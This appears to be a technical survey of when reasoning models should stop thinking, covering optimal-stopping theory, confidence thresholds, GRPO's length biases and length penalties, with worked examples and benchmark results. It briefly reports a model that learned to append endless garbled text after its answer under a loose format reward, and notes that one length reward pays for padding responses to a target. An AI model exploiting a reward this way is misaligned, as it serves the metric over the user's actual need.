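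Diminishing returns are enough to make a stopping problem monotone. *PROSE* (2026), which applies stopping theory to computers choosing partners for joint training, states the condition as an expected improvement per step that never rises and a penalty per step that never falls. Suppose a model's chance of being right starts at 0.50 and rises to 0.70, 0.80, 0.84 and 0.86 over four steps, and each step carries a penalty of 0.05. The one-step rule stops at 0.80 because the next step would add only 0.04, and no later stopping point is better.

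*Learning While Searching in the Continuous-Time Parking Problem* (2026) points out that the monotone case is sufficient but not necessary for the one-step rule to be optimal. It also shows by calculation that the rule can be suboptimal for a driver who learns while looking for a parking space.

The one-step rule becomes a confidence threshold only under further conditions. According to the course notes *Optimal stopping*, a threshold on some quantity is optimal if a higher value strengthens the case for stopping under the one-step rule and also makes higher values more likely at the next step. If that quantity is confidence, it must also include all the information relevant to what happens next. In *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026), the searcher doesn't know whether good offers are common or rare, and the cutoff rises or falls as the evidence changes. A reasoning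 model is in a similar position, because its trace gives evidence about how hard the problem is.

### Equal confidence, unequal prospects

Ehab and colleagues prove that a threshold on A can do far worse than the optimal rule even when A is known exactly. Their proof uses a problem with two equally likely states. The model has the same small chance of being right in both, but in one it is a single token away from the solution, and in the other it is making no progress toward it.

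Let this chance be 0.10 and let λ be 0.01. In the good state, one more token guarantees a right answer. In the bad state, continuing adds 79 more tokens and ends in a wrong answer.

| State | Payoff of answering now | Payoff of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| One token from the solution | 0.10 | 1 − 0.01 = **0.99** |
| Dead end | **0.10** | 0 − 0.79 = −0.79 |

Under the optimal rule, the model continues in the good state and answers in the bad one, so it earns ½ × 0.99 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.545. A threshold on A cannot distinguish the two states. If the threshold is 0.10 or lower, the model answers in both and earns 0.10. If it is higher, the model continues in both and earns ½ × 0.99 − ½ × 0.79 = 0.10.

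The ratio between the optimal rule's result and the best threshold's has no upper limit. If an answer given now has probability ε of being correct and the dead end is long enough, the optimal rule earns (1 − λ)/(2ε) + ½ times as much as the best threshold. This ratio is 5.45 in the example, and it would be 50 with ε = 0.01 and a dead end of 97 tokens. The absolute difference in this construction is always less than half a correct answer per question.

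A penalty of one percentage point per token is unrealistically high, but only the penalty multiplied by the length matters. At λ = 10⁻⁴, the highest penalty Ehab and colleagues used for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a solution 100 tokens away and a dead end of 7,900 tokens give the same payoffs as a solution one token away and a dead end of 79 tokens at the higher penalty.

Part of the loss arises because the threshold rule never lets the model give up. Wald's test also stops when confidence in one hypothesis is very low, because confidence in the other is then high. But a rule that waits for high confidence in an answer keeps a model working on a hopeless question until it reaches the token limit. If the model could also stop after the first token of the dead end, when its chance is still 0.10, a high threshold combined with a one-token limit would earn 0.54, almost as much as the optimal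 rule.

The proof also assumes that the optimal rule can distinguish the two states. If nothing in the trace differed between them, no rule could earn more than 0.10. Gong and colleagues reach the same general conclusion, that the decision to stop must depend on the current state when the value of another step varies. Experiments are needed to measure how well a program can recognize a promising trace.

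### Jumps and deadlines

The one-step rule solves this problem easily because the solution is one token away, but it fails when progress comes in jumps. *Learning When to Think* (Salla and Stepputtis, 2026), a paper on neural networks that refine an internal representation before acting, gives an example with three steps, each with a penalty of 1. Stopping after the first or second step is worth 0, and stopping after the third is worth 3. Taking all three steps is best, but the one-step rule stops after the first.

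*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a text on stopping theory, describes rules that look k steps ahead. A rule with k = 2 would correctly continue in this example, but it would still miss a gain three steps away.

A deadline causes a different problem, because the confidence needed to stop then depends on how many steps are left. In the earlier argument, the chance of being right stays at 0.40 after one step and reaches 0.90 after two, with a penalty of 0.05 per step. A model at 0.40 should continue if it has two steps left but answer if it has only one, because one step isn't enough to finish the argument.

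In the house sale, the threshold changes more gradually. Suppose buyers withdraw any offer the owner doesn't accept at once. The cutoff is still 80 if there is no deadline. With a deadline, the owner must take the last offer, which is worth 50 on average, so the owner should accept the one before it if it is at least 48, which is 50 minus the advertising cost. Working backwards, the cutoff is about 60 with two offers still to come, 66 with three and 70 with four. It falls as the deadline approaches because there is less to gain by waiting. An owner who can go back to old offers keeps the cutoff at 80 until the end, because that problem is monotone and the owner only has to consider the next offer.

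When a reasoning model may need several steps to make progress, the confidence required to stop should fall as the model approaches its token limit. A fixed threshold will tend to be too low early in the trace or too high near the end.

### What the confidence signals leave out

In practice A is unknown, so a stopping rule relies on a substitute. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers (0.69 for an even split between two, 0.20 for a 95–5 split), but it is also low when the model is confident and wrong. Answer agreement measures whether successive forced exits give the same answer, but a model that keeps making the same mistake also scores well. The probability of the end-of-thinking marker measures how likely the model is to stop by itself, but this depends on stopping habits learned in training as well as on the state of the problem. None of these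 signals directly measures how much the model would benefit from more reasoning.

The classifier in *ESTAR* gets closer to this. It learns to predict whether stopping now would give the same answer as the full trace. Besides the model's current preference among answers, it uses the number of times the leading answer has changed, how fast confidence is rising and whether the rise is levelling off. It can identify some dead ends, because it learns to stop when the full trace would end on the same wrong answer. The prediction still doesn't account for how many tokens continuing would use, so it treats a correction 200 tokens away the same as one 20,000 tokens away.

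If a program could calculate A minus the continuation value, the best rule would be to stop when the result reached zero. That rule is also a threshold, so the theorem rules out a fixed threshold on the chance that the current answer is right, but not thresholds on scores that also reflect what may happen if the model keeps thinking.

### Thresholds in practice

A fixed confidence threshold can shorten traces substantially with little loss of accuracy. With Qwen3-8B, *ESTAR*'s classifier and a threshold of 0.9 kept at least 95% of the full-trace accuracy on five benchmarks. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.8% while the average trace shrank from 2,412 tokens to 549. On the 2025 AIME, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.7%, or one problem out of 30, with half the tokens. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that the classifier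 had not been trained on, the same threshold lowered accuracy by 0.6 points and cut traces to less than half their length.

Ehab and colleagues' experiments also include a near tie. On OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, their trained stopping rule averaged 82.7% accuracy with 2,189 tokens, while a threshold on a second model's judgment of whether the reasoning was sufficient averaged 82.9% with 2,181. Their rule did better on the other two models. The near tie probably occurred because confidence and the prospects of further reasoning are usually correlated in real traces, so pairs of states like those in the theorem are uncommon or make little difference to the average.

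Other results are much less stable. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop When Enough* that no single threshold suits every task. They tested HALT-CoT, which stops when the entropy of the answer falls below a set level, and DEER, which uses the model's confidence in a trial answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, HALT-CoT saved less than 1% of tokens with Qwen3-8B but about a third with gpt-oss-20b, without lowering accuracy on either. On MATH-500, DEER reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 91.4% to 51.2% but raised gpt-oss-20b's from 80.8% to 83.2%. Sun and colleagues reproduced both methods to compare with their own, so some of the failures may come from the implementation or the settings.

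Their alternative, REFRAIN, detects steps that reconsider a provisional answer but closely repeat earlier text. It tries several similarity thresholds across questions and favours those that have recently given confident answers with few tokens. With Qwen3-8B, this saved 22% to 54% of tokens on four benchmarks, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 points. The threshold changes between questions but stays fixed within each trace, so the method adapts to different tasks but does not solve the deadline problem.

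### When an entropy threshold is nearly optimal

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, gives conditions under which a fixed entropy threshold comes close to the best possible rule. Guo models a trace as a Markov chain, a process in which the next reasoning state depends only on the current one. Each step costs λ, now counted per step instead of per token, and has at most a small chance ε of introducing an error. After an initial period, uncertainty about the answer must shrink on average by at least a fixed fraction γ per step, apart from a small amount that errors add back. The rule is then to stop when the entropy falls to

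h = (λ/γ) × ln(1/λ)

With λ = 0.025 and γ = 0.3, this threshold is about 0.31, roughly the entropy of a 91–9 split between two answers. If each step reduces uncertainty by less, the model should stop at a higher entropy. Guo proves that the threshold rule's expected loss exceeds the best rule's by at most an amount proportional to ε.

These conditions exclude the kind of problem in Ehab and colleagues' proof, because if uncertainty shrinks at about the same rate from every state, states with equal entropy would benefit about equally from more reasoning. Guo also relates the rule to Wald's test and notes that the separate guarantee for HALT-CoT assumes that tokens are independent of one another once the answer is fixed, but the steps of a real trace are not independent in this way.

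The formal guarantee covers few real traces. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, Guo estimates that the initial period lasts about 55 steps, while the average trace has 12.4. The guarantee therefore applies to about 4% of traces there, and to fewer than 1% on harder competition problems. For shorter traces, Guo proves a weaker bound that allows an extra loss of λ times the length of the initial period. At λ = 0.025, this extra loss is about 1.4. Giving a wrong answer immediately loses only 1, so the bound isn't useful at that value of λ.

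The rule did better in experiments than this coverage suggests. Across several benchmarks, it achieved on average 81% of an oracle's reduction in expected loss. The program used a running average of next-token entropy, which is easier to obtain than the entropy of the answer but also rises when there are several likely ways to phrase the same thing. The result is therefore evidence that this simpler signal works on those benchmarks, but it doesn't test whether the proof's conditions hold.

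## What rewarding only correct answers teaches about stopping

Developers often train reasoning models with a *correctness-only reward*, which depends on whether the final answer is right and not on the length of the trace. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, used the simplest version, a reward of 1 if the response contains the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. A correctness-only reward corresponds to λ = 0 in the payoff A − λL.

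### When tokens are free

When λ is zero, the Bellman equation has no penalty for further tokens, so answering early is better only if more reasoning would lower the chance of being right. An ideal reasoner can always keep its earlier answer, so it never gains by stopping before the length limit.

Reasoning that looks wasteful to a user can therefore be optimal under the training reward. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right, and 5,000 more tokens of checking would raise this to 95.2%. If a user values a correct answer at 1 and each token saved at 10⁻⁵, the checking gains 0.002 but uses tokens worth 0.05, so the model should stop. The training reward counts only the 0.002 gain, so under that reward the model should keep checking.

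With no penalty per token, the reward also doesn't determine when the model should stop once further writing won't change its answer. Stopping now and stopping 10,000 tokens later earn the same reward, so the length of the trace depends on other things, such as the model's earlier habits and side effects of the training algorithm. Without a penalty to oppose it, even a small side effect can change the length a lot over thousands of training steps.

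### What makes models stop anyway

Models stop before the limit partly because they learn to do so from example traces before reinforcement learning begins. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong this influence can be. The researchers trained Ant Group's Ling-2.5 models by reinforcement learning without example traces, and the models' own traces became long and repetitive. They then sampled several answers to each question, kept the shortest correct trace, and had the model remove passages it judged redundant. They trained the original base model on the results, and it learned to write much shorter traces. The trillion-parameter version's accuracy on the 2026 AIME rose from 84.2% to 88.1%.

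The length limit is another reason to stop. A trace that reaches the limit before giving an answer earns nothing, so continuing is risky near the limit. If the model would be right 80% of the time by answering now, and 1,000 more tokens carry a 10% chance of reaching the limit before answering, continuing puts 0.08 of expected reward at risk. This risk is absent far from the limit, so a higher limit should lead to longer traces. Tang and colleagues found that doubling the limit for the 104-billion-parameter Ling-2.5-flash from about 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response length but improved the reward only slightly.

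Models may also learn to stop because further reasoning can change a right answer to a wrong one, which would not happen to an ideal reasoner. But when late reasoning corrects about as many answers as it spoils, as it seemed to in Ehab and colleagues' MATH-500 results, rewarding only correct answers does little to teach the model either to stop or to continue.

Some rewards also require a proper ending. Tang and colleagues first required only tags around the reasoning, and Ling-2.5-flash learned to add endless garbled text after its answer. Its responses grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat. The problem went away when a response had to close its answer tags and then end to receive any reward. This example concerns the end of the whole response, not the end-of-thinking marker, but it clearly shows a model failing to learn to stop because it got no reward for stopping.

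### How GRPO scores a group of answers

To see which side effects the algorithm can have, we need to look at how it turns a reward into a change in the model. In GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, the model answers the same question several times, often 8 or 16. A program gives each answer a reward and compares it with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

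Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer, including the end-of-thinking marker, gets that answer's advantage, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers the token's probability. The algorithm also *clips* the update to prevent large jumps, so a token has no further effect once its probability has moved far enough in the intended direction.

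If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens often. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) generated eight answers to each problem in two popular training sets. Only 46.9% of the problems in one set and 27.1% in the other got both right and wrong answers.

GRPO therefore gives no direct feedback about stopping on questions that the model always gets right, which are the ones where shorter traces would be safest. Any change in when the model stops on these questions has to come from training on other questions. Tang and colleagues tracked easy questions that their model answered correctly at the first attempt and found that its responses kept getting longer during training. They call this *length inertia*. It probably happens because habits learned on harder questions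 spread to easy ones and nothing in the reward discourages them.

### Dividing by length

Standard GRPO averages the update over the tokens in each response, so the weight on each token is the advantage divided by the length of the response. For advantages of +1 and −1, the weights are:

| Outcome | Response of 1,000 tokens | Response of 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.001 | +0.00025 |
| Wrong | −0.001 | −0.00025 |

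Each token in the long wrong response receives a quarter of the penalty. Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that GRPO favours shorter correct responses and longer wrong ones.

Suppose a trace has gone wrong beyond repair, so its advantage will be −1 whatever happens next. After 1,000 tokens, the model is equally likely to stop or continue to 4,000. (The answer is short enough to ignore.) Without the division, both outcomes have a weight of −1. Lowering both probabilities equally leaves the odds unchanged, so on average the model learns nothing about when to stop.

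With the division, stopping has a weight of −0.001 and running on has −0.00025, for an average of −0.000625. The difference between stopping's weight and the average, −0.000375, changes the probability of stopping. Because this difference is negative, stopping becomes less likely, even though running on is just as certain to fail. If the trace has already secured the right answer, all the signs reverse and stopping becomes more likely.

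So the division teaches a model to keep going when it is failing and to finish quickly when it is succeeding. Which effect is larger depends on how often the model is right. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, note that low accuracy during training leads to longer responses and high accuracy to shorter ones. A penalty on each token would have the opposite effect on failing traces, since a hopeless question is the first place to save tokens.

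### What happens without the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". It divides each response's total loss by the same constant, such as the token limit, instead of by the response's length. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, since that division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

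They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with both methods on competition mathematics. Under both, responses became longer as the reward rose, so the division can't explain all of the growth. But once the reward began to level off, responses kept growing under GRPO but grew much less under Dr. GRPO. On five benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were also substantially shorter. Part of the steady growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses, which many researchers took as a sign of more advanced reasoning, may therefore have been a by-product of the GRPO formula.

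Liu, Chen and colleagues also found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, the older algorithm on which GRPO builds, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every text fills a window of the same size.

Later evidence for the bias varies in quality. *R²PO* (2026) compares a model's answers to 100 school mathematics questions early and late in GRPO training. Wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while right answers stayed at 212. This matches the formula's prediction, but the increase is only 5% and the sample is small.

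*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) argues from experiments on arithmetic tasks that responses grow because GRPO gives every token the same advantage and then divides by the response's length. The division is a more convincing cause than the equal advantages. When the only reward comes at the end, every token in a response leads to the same total reward, so giving them all the same advantage is correct on average. In the example above, equal advantages without the division left the odds of stopping unchanged.

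Mu and colleagues report that their findings held after they removed the length bias. They had trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 7B on only right answers, only wrong answers, or both. The models trained only on wrong answers depended more on long traces. When responses were limited to 8,192 tokens, the 7B model trained only on wrong answers lost 3.9 points on the 2024 AIME, while the one trained only on right answers lost 1.3. These results measure accuracy, not length, but they suggest that learning from failures can lead to longer reasoning even without the length bias.

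Tang and colleagues report almost the opposite of what Liu, Chen and colleagues found. Ling-2.5-flash's responses grew much longer when the researchers did not divide by length, and stayed about the same length when they did. They argue that without the division, a long correct response contributes a larger total update because it has more tokens. They therefore leave the division out at first to encourage long reasoning and add it later to control length.

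The two results conflict less than they seem to. In both, responses grew without the division while longer reasoning was improving the reward. The results differ on the division's effect, which may depend on the share of right answers, since the bias can work in either direction. The two teams also used different update rules, and Ling-2.5-flash is about 70 times larger than Qwen2.5-1.5B. The formula alone is therefore not a safe basis for predicting whether a given model's traces will grow.

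### When traces get shorter

A related algorithm, GSPO, can shorten traces. GRPO compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the answer, and clips each token separately. GSPO averages this change over the whole response and clips the response as a unit, which makes training more stable for some large models.

Liu, Yin and colleagues explain why this can affect length. In their settings, a wrong answer drops out of the update once the probability of its tokens has fallen by 0.2% on average, and a right answer drops out once it has risen by 0.25%. Many developers use such uneven limits to encourage exploration. More wrong answers than right ones drop out, so the right ones dominate the update. GSPO also divides by length, which favours short responses among the right ones, and the model's responses get shorter as a result. In GRPO, by contrast, the contributions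 of right and wrong answers roughly balance, and Liu, Yin and colleagues consider its length bias minor.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that takes images as well as text, with GRPO and GSPO under otherwise identical conditions. Responses got longer under GRPO and steadily shorter under GSPO. The reward included a small deduction for responses close to the length limit, but both runs had it, so it can't explain the difference. Multiplying each response's update by its length removed the bias and stopped the decline in length under GSPO.

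Response length also depended on the training questions. When Liu, Yin and colleagues added harder mathematics problems to the training set, responses got longer even under GSPO. Tang and colleagues trained Ling-2.5-flash with GSPO and saw little growth in response length, but no collapse. GSPO tends to shorten responses, but a real benefit from longer reasoning can outweigh that effect.

Traces can collapse even under GRPO itself. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on multiple-choice questions about sound recordings. In one run, 90% of the reward was for a correct answer and 10% for the right format, with no term for length. After a short plateau, the average response length shrank towards zero over the 400 training steps.

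Yu and colleagues describe this as a failure in which the model learned to answer without reasoning. But its accuracy on MMAU, a test of audio understanding, rose from 65.2% to 75.2%, and correct answers were all that the training rewarded. Many MMAU questions depend more on hearing the recording correctly than on working through several steps, so long reasoning may have done little to raise the model's accuracy. The researchers' method, which also rewards good reasoning and limits its length, reached 78.0%. Some written reasoning may therefore have been useful, although the gain could also have come from the more detailed feedback.

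GRPO can also shorten traces slightly in models that already reason at length. In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave three Qwen3 reasoning models further GRPO training on mathematics. The models' traces became 2% to 9% shorter, and their average accuracy fell by 0.3 to 2.1 points. Training without a penalty per token therefore does not always lengthen traces. It tends to do so when a model starts with short answers and longer work on the training questions earns more reward.

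### One score for a whole trace

Even an unbiased algorithm has trouble teaching a model when to stop, because it gives one reward to thousands of decisions. This is the *credit assignment* problem, the difficulty of working out which decisions led to a result. Suppose a model first reaches the right answer after 2,000 tokens, checks it several times, and stops after 5,000. It gets a reward of 1. It would also have got 1 for stopping at 2,000, and might have got 0 for stopping at 1,500. Training uses only the outcome that occurred, and that reward doesn't show whether the marker came too late or just in time.

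The other answers in the group help only a little. Those that stop earlier also reason differently, so a better result may have nothing to do with the stopping point. These differences average out over enough traces, but reliably distinguishing a stopping habit that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 82% of the time takes roughly 6,000 traces of each. A group of 16 gives almost no information about such a difference, although training combines evidence from many questions.

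Samineni and colleagues describe the situation as a *bandit* problem, named after slot machines, in which a player pulls one of several arms and sees only the payout. For GRPO, a complete response is one arm, whereas the Bellman equation compares stopping with continuing at every prefix. Samineni and colleagues also show that, under simplifying assumptions, GRPO amounts to repeatedly imitating the model's own right answers and moving away from its wrong ones. In their experiments, fine-tuning a model this way worked about as well as GRPO. On this view, reinforcement learning teaches stopping much as the earlier imitation stage does, except that the model now copies the endings of its own successful traces.

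Those endings can include a lot of unnecessary work. Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and located the first sentence in each trace from which a program could extract the correct answer. During training, words associated with checking became more common before and after that sentence. Successful traces also repeated their final answer more often than unsuccessful traces for the same question. GRPO gives every token in a successful trace the same positive advantage, so the model learns the repeated checking along with the reasoning that solved the problem.

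Training may plausibly strengthen repetition by mistake, but in this comparison repetition could instead be a sign that the model found its final answer early. A model that changes its answer near the end of a trace has little room to repeat the new one, and such traces may be wrong more often for other reasons. Some of the checking after the first correct answer may also be useful, because the model isn't told that the answer is correct.

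PPO partly solves this problem by training a second model to estimate the expected reward from each prefix. That estimate is close to what a stopping rule needs. GRPO omits this model because training it takes a lot of computing power.

Wei and colleagues instead create the missing comparison by shortening traces that continue after reaching the right answer. They cut each trace at a point from which the model can state that answer, and the model writes a new final response from there. Both versions go into the same GRPO group. The shortened version scores 1 if it is still right, an unshortened right answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −1. The method penalizes the original only for the reasoning that the shortened version leaves out.

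In tests on mathematics, science and programming, this cut the average number of thinking tokens by 28% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, 22% for Qwen3-8B and 25% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507. Average accuracy rose by 0.4 and 0.2 points for the first two and fell by 1.0 point for the third. On selected problems examined more closely, most of the savings came after the first correct answer. The program needs an answer key to decide where to cut, so the models could have learned to stop at the first plausible answer, right or wrong. The small changes in accuracy suggest that this rarely happened on these benchmarks.

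However, if the reward depends only on correctness, a shortened trace and its original both score 1 when both are right, so seeing the result of the earlier stop wouldn't teach the model to prefer it. The shortened trace would score higher only when the original went on to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Most of the token savings therefore depend on the extra point that Wei and colleagues give for stopping earlier.

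## How length penalties and token limits move the stopping point

Developers who want shorter traces add a *length penalty* to the training reward, which lowers the reward as the trace gets longer, or they limit the number of tokens. Either change penalizes additional tokens. The penalty per token can be constant, or it can depend on whether the answer is right, how long the trace already is, or how long other answers to the same question are. Each kind of penalty makes a different stopping rule optimal. Most apply to the whole response, including the final answer, which is usually short compared with the trace.

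### One price for every answer

The simplest penalty charges every token equally, whether or not the answer is right. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, trained Qwen3 models with the reward

y − L/Lmax

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the length, and Lmax is the longest response allowed in training, 6,144 tokens. This is the payoff A − λL with λ = 1/6,144, so the best rule under this reward is the one that the Bellman equation gives. The price is steep, because 1,000 more tokens must add 16 percentage points of accuracy. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right after 1,000 tokens and would have a 95% chance after 3,000. Answering now earns 0.70 − 0.16 = 0.54, and waiting earns 0.95 − 0.49 = 0.46. The model should answer now, with a 30% chance of being wrong.

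Training Qwen3-4B with this reward at first shortened responses without reducing accuracy. Later the average length rose again, mainly because wrong answers got longer. He et al. conjecture that continued pressure to be brief damaged the model's ability to complete a valid solution, so more and more of its responses became incoherent. GRPO's division by length may have contributed, since it weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer.

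GRPO also distorts the length penalty when it divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. Suppose a group consists of two wrong answers, with 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. Their rewards are −0.33 and −0.65, and their advantages after the division are +1 and −1. If the penalty per token were a hundred times smaller, the advantages would be the same. So on questions that the model always fails or always solves, even a tiny penalty pushes it towards shorter answers as strongly as a large one.

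A length penalty with a fixed weight can still work well on some tasks. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a penalty of 0.5 × L/Lmax and no reward for responses that hit the length limit. On a yes-or-no task about stories, the penalty balanced accuracy and length surprisingly well. The paper suggests that this kind of penalty may be harder to balance on long-form writing tasks.

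### Charging only right answers

Many developers subtract the penalty only when the answer is right, so that a wrong answer can never earn more by being short. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, give the usual form as 1 − γL for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, where γ is the price per token. Stopping then has an expected payoff of A × (1 − γL). Writing k more tokens and then answering is worthwhile if they raise A by more than

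A × γk / (1 − γ(L + k))

The required gain is proportional to A, so tokens are cheap when the model is probably wrong. Take γ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a model that has written 4,000 tokens and could write 1,000 more:

| Chance of being right now | Gain needed if all answers pay | Gain needed if only right answers pay |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 points | 6 points |
| 5% | 5 points | 0.3 points |

Under this reward, a model with almost no chance of success should keep going for a very small improvement. If it is certain to fail, trace length doesn't affect its reward. Discounting has the same weakness. As with other linear penalties, a right answer can also earn less than a wrong one, here when the trace exceeds 20,000 tokens.

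### Why such penalties lower accuracy

Peng and colleagues give two explanations for the accuracy that models often lose under these penalties. They call the first *dilution of length baseline*. If n of G answers in a group are right, and the right ones have an average length M, the advantage of a right answer before GRPO divides by the standard deviation is

(1 − n/G) − γ(L − (n/G) × M)

The formula compares a right answer's length, L, with (n/G) × M instead of with M, where n is the number of right answers in a group of G and M is their average length. When 4 of 16 answers are right and average 4,000 tokens, a right answer seems to be penalized for every token above 1,000. Peng and colleagues conclude that GRPO over-penalizes right answers, most of all on hard questions.

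The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show a bias towards shorter answers. With γ = 5 × 10⁻⁵, a right answer of 4,000 tokens has an advantage of 0.60 and one of 2,000 tokens has 0.70. The gap of 0.10 is γ times the difference in length, and it would be the same if all 16 answers were right. The penalty reduces the advantage of the 4,000-token answer from 0.75 to 0.60, but it also shrinks a wrong answer's advantage from −0.25 to −0.20. If all the right answers have the same length, dividing by the standard deviation cancels both changes.

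The second explanation is *difficulty-penalty mismatch*. A single γ may be too high for hard questions, which need long traces, and too low for easy ones, where the model could safely write less. A user who pays the same amount for every token should still want the same penalty on every question, and should accept that the model will stop before solving some hard ones. But a single γ is a mistake for a developer who wants to keep accuracy on hard questions and save tokens elsewhere.

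Their remedy, DDCA, compares the length of each right answer only with the other right answers, and multiplies the penalty by the share of answers that are right. A question with 2 right answers out of 8 therefore gets a quarter of the penalty strength of one with 8 out of 8. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 2,470 competition problems, and for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B they also removed each part of the remedy in turn:

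| Version | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.0%, 4,662 tokens | 21.9%, 12,158 tokens |
| Full method | 86.2%, 3,248 tokens | 26.5%, 9,616 tokens |
| Same penalty strength on all questions | 86.3%, 3,044 tokens | 21.9%, 8,992 tokens |
| Comparison with right and wrong answers | 86.5%, 3,973 tokens | 25.4%, 11,111 tokens |

Using the same strength everywhere reduced AIME accuracy by 4.6 points. This supports the mismatch explanation, but the drop is only about 1.4 problems out of 30, averaged over 16 runs. The last row fits the dilution explanation poorly. If mixing in wrong answers led to excessive penalties, that version should have produced the shortest traces, but its traces were longer than the full method's. Peng and colleagues describe the effect there as a weaker incentive to be brief.

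An ordinary linear penalty with GRPO hurt accuracy most visibly on easy questions. For DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, it cut responses on GSM8K from 1,700 tokens to 224 and accuracy from 86.9% to 77.2%. On the harder AIME 2025, responses fell from 8,301 tokens to 6,437 and accuracy from 31.1% to 27.5%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a likelier cause than a penalty that was too lenient on easy questions, which would not have this effect. When all the answers in a group are right, they differ only in length, so the push to shorten them is at full strength for any γ.

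He et al. also question whether harder problems generally benefit from more tokens. They sampled 64 answers per question from three Qwen3 models. On questions that a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy was highest near the average length of its right answers. On easier and harder questions, length made little difference. Their method, CARE, splits 16 answers into a shorter and a longer half. The reward penalizes tokens if the shorter half is more accurate, and gives a bonus for them, in effect a negative length penalty, if the longer half is more accurate.

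On four mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B scored 57.4% with 6,907 tokens when trained with CARE, compared with 54.8% with 7,767 tokens under ordinary GRPO. The signal is noisy. When the researchers used only 8 of the 16 answers, its direction matched the full group's in about 74% of the cases where the full group had a preference. Longer answers to the same question also often follow a different approach, so their higher accuracy doesn't show that continuing a short one would help.

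### Prices set by the other answers

Some penalties have no fixed price at all and compare each right answer with the others in its group. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) adds this term to the reward of a right answer:

−c × (L − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the lengths of the correct answers, and c depends on how hard the question is. The penalty per token is c divided by the standard deviation. Suppose c is 0.2. On an easy question with a standard deviation of 100 tokens, 100 extra tokens add a penalty of 0.2, equivalent to losing 20 percentage points of accuracy. On a hard question with a standard deviation of 4,000 tokens, the same 100 tokens add a penalty equivalent to losing half a percentage point.

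This schedule protects long work on hard questions, but it keeps penalizing answers that are longer than average, however short they all become. If the lengths also become more alike, the penalty per token rises. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) exempts answers up to the median length of the correct ones, but that median also falls as the model learns.

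Pressure on reasoning length for some questions can also affect others. The length inertia that Tang and colleagues describe probably spread from hard questions to easy ones, and *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) documents the same pattern for words associated with reasoning. A high length penalty on easy questions could likewise shorten reasoning on hard ones.

*S-GRPO* (Dai, Yang and Si, 2025) tested a penalty based on distance from the average length of correct answers. The penalty cut Qwen3-8B's responses by 41% across five benchmarks and raised its average accuracy from 81.9% to 82.6%, but it lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 64.4% to 55.0%.

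### A target length in the prompt

The user can also choose the length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each training question, with targets from 100 to 4,000 tokens. Their first reward, for a model called L1-Exact, was

y − α × |target − L|

with α = 0.0003. Below the target, this pays the model 0.3 for every 1,000 additional tokens, and above it charges the same amount. With a target of 2,000, a right answer after 1,000 tokens earns 0.70, and the same answer earns 1 if the model pads the response to 2,000. Stopping 1,000 tokens away from the target is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of being right by 30 points. The best rule is therefore close to stopping at the target, whatever the trace says.

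A second reward, for L1-Max, treats the target as a ceiling. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a right one earns

α × (target − L) + 0.5

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. If α is again 0.0003, a right answer earns 0.5 at the target and 0.8 when it is 1,000 tokens shorter. Tokens are free until about 1,667 before the target, and a right answer earns nothing once it is 1,667 tokens over. Like other penalties on right answers only, this doesn't charge for long failures.

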